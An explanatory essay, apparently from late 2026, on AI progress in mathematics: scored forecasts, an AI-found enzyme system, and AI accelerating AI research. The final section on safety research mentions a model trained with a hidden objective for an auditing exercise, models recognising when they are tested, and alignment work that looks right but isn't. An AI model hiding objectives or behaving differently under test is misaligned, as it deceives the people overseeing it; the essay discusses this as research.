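Explanation also needs people who can follow it. The Decoder reports that Gowers fears that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, there will be an enormous literature within a decade or two that no human community truly understands. A theorem could then stay unexplained because nobody was left who wanted to explain it.

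### Is taste more than a forecast?

Mathematical taste might be a special faculty, or it might be an ability to predict which ideas will prove fruitful. Poincaré came close to the second view, since he thought the most beautiful combinations were also the most useful. Hardy insisted that a theorem's seriousness lies in the ideas themselves and that its consequences are only evidence of it, but he also expected serious theorems to lead to important advances. So in practice, a machine that predicted fruitfulness well would make many of the same choices as a mathematician with good taste.

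Current agents seem to make up for poor judgment about what matters by searching more. Pharos, for example, proved far more facts than it needed for the Hartshorne conjecture. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far ahead. Poincaré's own account also involves producing many useless combinations and discarding most of them, so the difference between people and agents may be one of efficiency.

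The experiments suggest that a model can learn the current consensus about what matters. Recognizing when that consensus is wrong is harder. A model trained on citations in 1970 would probably have rated Erdős's kind of mathematics low, as human experts mostly did, and using the model to choose projects would have made that low opinion harder to overturn. Erdős kept working on his problems despite the experts' opinion.

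In a 1988 letter declining a prize, Alexander Grothendieck wrote that time is the only decisive test of whether new ideas are fertile. Researchers could run part of that test on a model without waiting, by training it only on papers from before a certain date and asking it which neglected work would later become central. Gangloff did something similar on a small scale, training on Mathlib's curated lists as they stood at four past dates. The theorems that people added to the lists within the next two and a half years had a median rank around the 88th percentile among all theorems not yet listed. But most of them were already standard results, so this is weak evidence of an ability to spot neglected work.

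## What did mathematicians predict, and how did the predictions fare?

Nearly all the dated forecasts that were wrong overestimated how long AI would take. They came from AI researchers and prediction markets as well as mathematicians. Some of the mathematicians' best-known cautious remarks were fair descriptions of the models they had tried, not forecasts.

### Remarks about the present

In September 2025, GPT-5 helped Scott Aaronson with a proof about quantum complexity classes. In a passage reposted by Willison (2025), he wrote, "Right now, it almost certainly can't write the whole research paper", at least not a correct and good one. Seven months later, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote up the sumset result that Gowers compared to a thesis chapter. Aaronson's remark went out of date quickly, but it wasn't a failed prediction, because he didn't say how long the limitation would last.

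In early 2026, Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist on the First Proof team, answered a school student's question about the fear that AI models would soon make mathematicians useless. According to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, a reprinted New York Times interview, he said that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'" and that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. That observation soon needed revising, because by May Isaac Rajagopal had called one of GPT-5.5 Pro's ideas completely original. But Hairer gave no date or test for his forecast that mathematics was safe, and mathematicians still have plenty to do.

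On 12 August 2026, Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but hadn't proved the hypothesis itself. This was correct and remained so for 100 days.

On 30 August, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, wrote in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) that the best models were "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks". His example was their encyclopedic knowledge of his field and neighbouring fields, but he declined to predict what AI might do next.

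### Forecasts about the olympiad

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared their odds that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano gave about 8% and Yudkowsky about 16%, according to the discussion of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

The outcome is some evidence for trusting Yudkowsky over Christiano on this question. It was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure (16%) as on Christiano's (8%), so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If AI had fallen short, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92/84). A single event can't show that either figure was wrong, since things with an 8% chance do sometimes happen.

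Early traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were more optimistic than either. One of them bet the market's probability down from 58% to 40%, still more than twice Yudkowsky's figure. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager against Michael Vassar that the person betting on AI seems to have won months before the deadline.

No AI system solved the hardest problem at the 2025 olympiad. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gave an 80% chance that one would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that several systems scored a perfect 42 in July.

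### Forecasts about research

Gowers (2017) wrote in the abstract for a talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". That forecast looks good so far. Nine years later, computers have surpassed people on some famous problems, though not on most of those they have been tried on.

Tao (2023), in *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, was more specific. He expected "2026-level AI", used properly and combined with tools such as proof checkers and internet search, to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". Those conditions matter, because AI proofs without a formal check still contain errors and bad citations. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet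 needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

Daniel Litt's bet is the best-documented wrong prediction. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write number theory papers on its own at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250. At those odds, he would break even on average if he had a 25% chance of losing, so by accepting he implied that he thought the chance was lower.

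The Manifold market *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the bet's terms in more detail. The AI had to work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. The deadline was March 2030, and Litt would be the judge. Traders gave Besiroglu a 63% chance of winning in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026.

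The traders were closer than Litt, but they reacted little to news. In February 2026 Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). Because Litt was also the judge of the bet, the traders' estimate of 63% two months later looks low.

Litt conceded in August, after OpenAI had announced its ten results. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* quotes him as saying the event "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon. The quasi-Riemann proof that OpenAI released in October is a strong candidate for that event, because it is an important result in number theory and OpenAI's model produced most of that release from single prompts. If the proof meets Litt's standard, it did so nearly three and a half years before the deadline. The later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify, because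 Levent Alpöge guided it.

When he made the bet, Litt also said that AI would quite likely be *involved* in such a paper by 2030. That prediction was right, and it shows that his doubts were mainly about autonomy.

Cotra gave a 20% chance that in 2026 AI would write from scratch a paper that could get into a top journal or conference. In August she judged that AI had beaten this forecast "in spirit", because it had solved more than a dozen real open questions. Several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper, so she called the outcome ambiguous.

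Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who had used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture in optimization theory, expected AI to help produce "really impressive, substantial discoveries" within about a year. Quanta Magazine published his forecast in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* in April 2026, after he had joined OpenAI. The unit distance disproof came the next month.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote after the proof that "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier." He didn't name the forecasters or say whether 2035 was their median. If it was, their median was nine years too late, even though the quasi-Riemann proof had already been public for over a month.

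The night before Alpöge's announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and pointed to the quasi-Riemann result. An anonymous commenter on Aaronson's blog reports having confidently predicted a proof and bet a penny on whether it would come by the end of 2027. People who turn out to be right are more likely to mention it afterwards, so the comment is weak evidence of how many others expected a proof that soon.

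Tao made a less noticed forecast that proved accurate. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that mathematics was "very, very close" to having a major result that was proved and verified but that no human could understand and explain. The Riemann proof fitted this description four months later.

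Whether a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems has been settled can depend on its wording. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that a formal check alone doesn't satisfy the prize rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance. If the report is accurate, the question of when AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis has an answer, but the question of when AI will win the prize is still open.

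### The forecasts scored

In the table, "too late" means the forecast put the event later than it happened. The last row is a forecast in An, in *Forward looking*, for proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean.

| Date | Forecast | What would count as success | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky 16%: IMO gold by 2025 | Gold-level score | Happened in July 2025 | Odds low; no date to compare |
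| May 2023 | $500 bet on IMO gold by 2026 | Gold-level score | Happened in July 2025 | None |
| June 2023 | Tao: AI a trustworthy co-author in 2026 | Reliable research help, with tools | Largely met when Lean checks the proof | None |
| March 2025 | Litt: under 25% for *Annals*-level papers by 2030 | Litt's judgement of quality | Conceded in August 2026 | About 3½ too late |
| January 2026 | Cotra 80%: hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | A full solution | Happened in July 2026 | None |
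| January 2026 | Cotra 20%: a top paper from scratch in 2026 | A publishable paper | Mathematics yes, writing disputed | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Ryu: substantial AI-assisted discoveries in about a year | Not defined | Unit distances, May 2026 | Nearly 1 too late |
| July 2026 | Tao: a verified major proof nobody understands is very close | Such a proof | Happened in November 2026 | None |
| November 2026 | Forecasters, according to Yudkowsky: Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | A proof | Proved in November 2026 | 9 too late |
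| Early 2026 | An: AI writes and checks research proofs better than the median mathematician by the end of 2026 | A comparison with mathematicians | Writing probably met; checking unclear | Due this month |

An's forecast looks precise but is hard to score. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems in First Proof's third batch. A typical mathematician would probably solve fewer, because most of the batch would be outside their field. But nobody has given a random sample of mathematicians the same problems, or compared AI checkers with typical referees on the same proofs.

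### Forecasts that are still open, or can't be scored

Two Manifold markets on whether AI would become superhuman at mathematics stood at 18%. One of them, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, was at that level in September 2025. It requires AI to be able to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists can solve, before artificial general intelligence arrives.

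The other price, from April 2026, is for Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, whose test may be much easier than its title suggests. The market compares AI with "a human mathematician" working without AI on a typical open conjecture for the same length of time. Most mathematicians would have almost no chance on a conjecture outside their own field, so an AI system could pass with a low success rate, such as GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

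The AI researcher Jacob Hilton sets a much higher bar in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. The system he describes would take a couple of hours to formally prove or disprove anything that a human mathematician could have settled informally in about ten years. He forecasts the order of events rather than their dates, so his forecast fails only if AI automates most other work before such a system arrives or at about the same time.

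Two of Gowers's forecasts are still unresolved. In May 2026 he guessed that by 2029 mathematical research would have "changed out of all recognition". He also expects models to pass a test of originality that he proposed, described in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. A model would pass by finding a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which is about large sets of points with no three in a line. That solution greatly improved on the old bounds, using a method unlike anything Gowers had considered trying. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture might already qualify, given what Dana Moshkovitz said about its new construction, but only Gowers can judge whether it is surprising enough.

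Litt told Howlett in early 2026 that he didn't expect to be useless in five years and expected to be doing his best work, a prediction that can't be checked until 2031.

Some other predictions are too vague to score. Fortune (2026) recalled that Christian Szegedy of Google had warned of a "supermathematician" about five years earlier, but the article gives no target year or definition. *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025) reports on a talk about superhuman AI mathematicians by the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, whose prediction is similarly hard to test. Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI in July 2026 that AI would "very shortly" become superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do. He set no deadline, though he will have been wrong if that still hasn't happened in several years.

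Some of the more reassuring forecasts are impossible to refute. Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that if machines took over much of what counts as research, mathematicians would reclassify it as computation. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, expects people to supply new theories while AI handles technical details, and expects people to then redefine what counts as a technical detail. Both may well be right about how mathematicians will behave. But the forecast that AI will handle only technical details can't turn out wrong if every task AI masters is then called a technical detail.

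### Why did so many people expect slower progress?

One reason is that people judged from what they had seen, which was often out of date. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Understanding AI that mathematicians often comment on current capabilities without trying to predict future ones. Castelvecchi reported that models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages, but added that Google's internal models could already do better. By August 2026 an internal version of Claude had produced the 108-page manuscript on the six-dimensional sphere, though Alpöge directed it.

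Unfamiliarity with AI tools can't fully explain why mathematicians didn't expect such rapid progress. Peyré (2026) writes in *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »* that until summer 2026 his colleagues had had few chances to see these tools work on their own research topics. But he had followed reasoning models closely for about a year and a half, and he too was far from imagining that they would get this far so quickly.

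Litt told Be Giant that his prediction was wrong because he had imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper would be able to write any of them. In fact, AI did high-quality work in "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics and still lacked many human skills. Some of the missing skills were easier to acquire than he had expected, and the models didn't need others because they were so far ahead of people in different ways.

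*From Solvers to Research* treats benchmark scores, completed formalizations and new research results as different achievements rather than successive levels on one scale. It rejects the view that research is a single ability, all of which AI must acquire before producing anything important. Sceptics who make this mistake will expect a long wait if they can name one missing part. The same mistake can also make people too optimistic, if they see AI prove a famous theorem and conclude that it can do everything else a mathematician does.

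Litt told Castelvecchi he was puzzled that models with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning weren't already making big discoveries. He also said that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math". Without that knowledge, it was hard to tell whether the models lacked one small thing or many large ones.

Many people also treated the gap between contests and research as more stable than it was. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt rated the open problems AI had solved by then as equivalent to middling or easy IMO problems. That was a reasonable description, but it didn't show that harder problems were far off. Human careers may have made the gap look wider, since medallists usually spend years on a doctorate before doing important research. AI systems took ten months to get from IMO gold to the unit distance disproof.

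Tsimerman thinks people keep wrongly predicting what AI can't do. He recalled that they first said AI would never do mathematics, then that it would do contests but never research. He was just as doubtful of the claim that it wouldn't build theories. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident claims about AI's limits, but they don't prove that AI will build theories. Burnham thinks the evidence so far fits either outcome.

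### What the optimists left out

Optimists were right about when AI would prove important theorems, but they often treated proving theorems as all of research. Cotra says she was mostly thinking about the mathematics when she forecast a publishable paper. Her critics were thinking about the writing, which is still a weakness of AI systems. In an April essay, Bessis argued that if the real product of mathematics is understanding, AI could take over proving theorems and barely affect mathematics.

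The predictions also left out theory building. Peyré says the best part of his work is noticing, in conversation with a colleague, that one idea might explain two distant problems, and then slowly building a concept that others can use. Xie surveyed OpenAI's October results and found no new foundational theory. A forecast that AI would "do research mathematics" by 2026 would therefore have been right about some of the hardest problems but premature about theory building.

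Some optimists also treat other people's expectations as evidence of what AI can do. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, opens by contrasting the view that AI can carry out research but not choose its direction with Tsimerman's move to OpenAI on the day he won his Fields Medal. Tsimerman's move shows what he expects from AI and how worried he is about its safety, but not that a model can choose a direction for research.

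### Did mathematicians do worse than AI researchers and forecasters?

In this small and uneven sample, mathematicians didn't predict worse than others. Litt did worse than Besiroglu and the Manifold traders, but Tao's two forecasts were among the best in the table. Two well-known AI safety researchers put the odds of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at 8% and 16%. If Yudkowsky's account is right, forecasters made the largest error on the Riemann hypothesis. Cotra, who forecasts AI professionally, said in August that AI progress in mathematics was clearly well ahead of her predictions for the year.

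The bigger difference was that forecasters tended to give probabilities and dates, which other people can check, while mathematicians more often described what a model had got wrong. Readers who took these descriptions as forecasts found many of them out of date within months.

Mathematicians also changed their minds quickly once the results reached important problems. In April 2026, nobody Quanta Magazine interviewed thought AI would replace mathematicians. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in which 25 Fields medallists state that language models can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". The two views are compatible, since mathematicians do more than solve problems, but few mathematicians would have signed such a statement a year earlier.

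## What does the mathematical case imply for automating science and AI research?

AI systems went from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months, and many people infer that other kinds of research will soon follow. Liu cautiously expects techniques that work in mathematics to transfer to theoretical physics, software engineering and GPU-kernel optimisation (speeding up the small programs that run on AI chips). But he also says mathematics is a convenient testbed because correctness is objective in principle and there is no noise from the physical world. Research without these advantages may take longer to automate.

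The inference from mathematics to other fields is also vague. Tao presents the general claim about AI and mathematics as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, will manage some research tasks with some success rate. A modest version of this claim is already true of biology and AI research. Whether more ambitious versions hold depends on features that differ a lot between fields.

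### Four fields compared

| Field | Cost of checking a result | Speed of feedback | Can people state the goal in advance? | Scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Low with a Lean proof, otherwise experts' time | Minutes to days | Yes for open problems, less so for new theories | Few |
| Laboratory science | High, because it takes experiments | Often weeks or more | Often, as with a protein that must bind a target | Physical work, sometimes computing power |
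| AI research | Low for a program's speed, high for a large training run | Minutes to months | Often for efficiency, less so for general ability | Computing power |
| AI safety research | Low for tests with known answers, otherwise very high | Minutes for such tests, perhaps years for real risks | Only partly | Computing power, access to the strongest models |

These are rough judgements, and every field has easier and harder parts. A recent result shows how quick checking can be in mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Liu reports that Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, with Claude's help, announced such grids in August 2026 for all twelve sizes below 2,000 where nobody had one. The smallest has 668 rows. A program can confirm it in about a second by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, regardless of how anyone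 found the grid.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come from areas where verification is relatively fast. It also describes a project where verification is slow, in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked, and Claude succeeded on 14 of the targets. Each design session took 24 or 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for a specialist, but laboratory testing still takes weeks.

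Suppose design and testing each used to take four weeks. Cutting design to two days makes that step 14 times as fast, but it only shortens the whole project from 56 days to 30, which is less than twice as fast. A binding protein is also only the first step towards a drug, and Anthropic says many of the later delays have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

Laboratory work can get faster too. Adaptyv, one of the two testing companies, has an automated laboratory that accepts designs directly from AI agents. The company says the laboratory runs experiments many times faster than scientists with pipettes. This is plausible, though Adaptyv has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the service. Automation speeds up experiments less when they depend on how fast an animal ages or a patient recovers.

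AI agents can struggle even with the digital part of biology. In a case study Anthropic published, the strongest models didn't reliably retrieve the right virus sequences from a public database. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once they had a dedicated retrieval tool, so this obstacle was fairly easy to remove.

### The enzyme finding

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a long run of repeating DNA. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool.

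*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. The finding came from a side path, when an agent reading raw DNA noticed repeats, counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

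It is less clear how much people guided the work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares this with the technical report, which describes a search in which no one intervened and a later analysis in which the authors gave directions while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's announcement also says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, which is hard to reconcile with the directions given during the analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote more carefully that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

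Who found it first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Nobody has published evidence that settles either question.

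The more important objection for automation concerns what counts as a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports one biologist's view that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. By early October, Anthropic didn't know what this system does and hadn't shown that the enzyme is active. The agents took less than a day to find something worth investigating, but people then had to investigate it in a laboratory. Proving a theorem has no equivalent second step, because a valid proof settles the question.

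### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI research includes a lot of programming, which agents are good at. Buntz (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying, "My job is to write loops." His loops keep an agent working until it meets a defined condition. This works well when the condition is that a program passes its tests, but less well when nobody can write the condition down.

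In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They estimated that they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive, but most said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that neither study is a good guide to the present. Both studies also look at people's productivity, which is different from the pace of AI progress.

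*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has more recent and much larger data, although it covers software in general. The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. With all the tools together, developers recorded 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software.

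The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because such agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, code changes rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with 30%, though the gap is still large. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

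Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, meaning stages of production that AI hasn't sped up and that limit the whole. Someone has to review the code, test it and decide whether it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so neither can easily replace the other. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

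Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what AI supplies, H is human effort and Y is the result. Start with X = H = 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of X can't raise it by more than 26% unless H rises too.

AI may remove this limit by taking over reviewing and testing as well. Release counts also don't measure quality or include the software AI companies write for internal use. But the study found the same pattern after release. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four app marketplaces it examined. Either many of the extra apps weren't much good or users hadn't found them. Research could develop a similar problem if agents produced more results than anyone could evaluate, as Tao expects in mathematics.

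### Is solving checkable problems enough to speed up AI development?

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. More recent arguments don't require a machine that surpasses people at everything. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that AI with superhuman coding ability would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold, even before AI surpassed people in research judgement. They based this forecast on judgement rather than measurement.

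Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also writing in 2025, looked at what would happen if AI did all the research needed to improve AI software. They argued that progress would speed up without new chips if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubled the quality of the software. Otherwise, new ideas would become harder to find faster than better AI could compensate.

Others expect tighter limits. Economists including Charles Jones and Philippe Aghion have used weak-link models of the economy in general to show that completely automating some tasks can still produce only a limited gain. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett applied a similar argument to research. They said that research depends on experiments and other inputs as well as reasoning, and that AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for their experiments. Others think the scarce input is judgement,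 because someone must decide which experiments are worth the computing power and what their results mean.

The mathematical record is evidence against the strongest claims about the need for judgement. AI systems proved important theorems without choosing the problems, because mathematicians had already compiled long lists of them. AI developers also have lists of problems, such as making training cheaper and programs faster, and software can measure progress on both. These gains also help produce further gains, because an agent that cuts the time an experiment takes by 20% lets the same chips run 25% more experiments.

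The mathematical record is much less informative about computing power, which may be the more serious limit. OpenAI could try about 4,000 mathematical problems because each attempt was fairly cheap. No company can afford 4,000 attempts at its largest training run. Researchers test ideas on small models first, but an idea that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Judgement becomes more valuable when each attempt is expensive, so the limits on judgement and computing power reinforce each other.

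AI development could therefore speed up considerably before AI has good judgement about research, particularly where small experiments are reliable. The size of the speedup depends on how often they are reliable, which can't be inferred from mathematics.

### Will safety research keep up?

If AI first automates the work that is easiest to check, it may speed up some kinds of AI research much more than others. Suppose it makes capabilities research five times as fast and safety research twice as fast. After a year, capabilities research would have made five years of progress at the old rate, and safety research two. People would then have much more capable systems and understand less about how to control them than if both had sped up equally.

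Much of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is hard to check. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model more honest on a set of questions, but it is much harder to tell whether the method will still work on a more capable model that can recognise when people are testing it. Even if Lean verified a formal proof that a system was safe, someone would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions described the real system.

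John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that the main danger from early automated alignment research is work that looks right but isn't. Training models on the approval of people who can't spot the mistakes would be enough to cause this, even if nobody built a deceptive model. Mathematics gives some reason to take this seriously. AI reviewers have repeatedly missed errors in written proofs, even though mathematicians agree on what counts as an error, which alignment researchers often don't.

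One reply is that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Jan Leike made this argument in 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI, and the next year the company announced that it would try to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Wentworth worries about the cases where judging isn't easy enough. Leike's argument applies very well to proofs formalized in Lean, less well to long written proofs, and probably least well to informal arguments about future AI systems.

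Researchers can also turn some safety questions into tests with known answers. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, failed. Developers could score automated safety researchers on many such exercises, as First Proof does with mathematical problems. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

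The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, where experiments give feedback, from conceptual research, where people rely mainly on argument. He suggested in 2025 that automating the empirical kind first could help people evaluate AI's conceptual work, for example by giving them better ways to detect whether a model is being honest. On this view, this order could help safety if the better tools arrive before people have to rely on the conceptual work.

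Developers can also influence that order by deciding where to use their computing power. OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but disbanded the team less than a year later. More computing power would mainly help with questions that experiments can answer, so it wouldn't be enough for the conceptual work.
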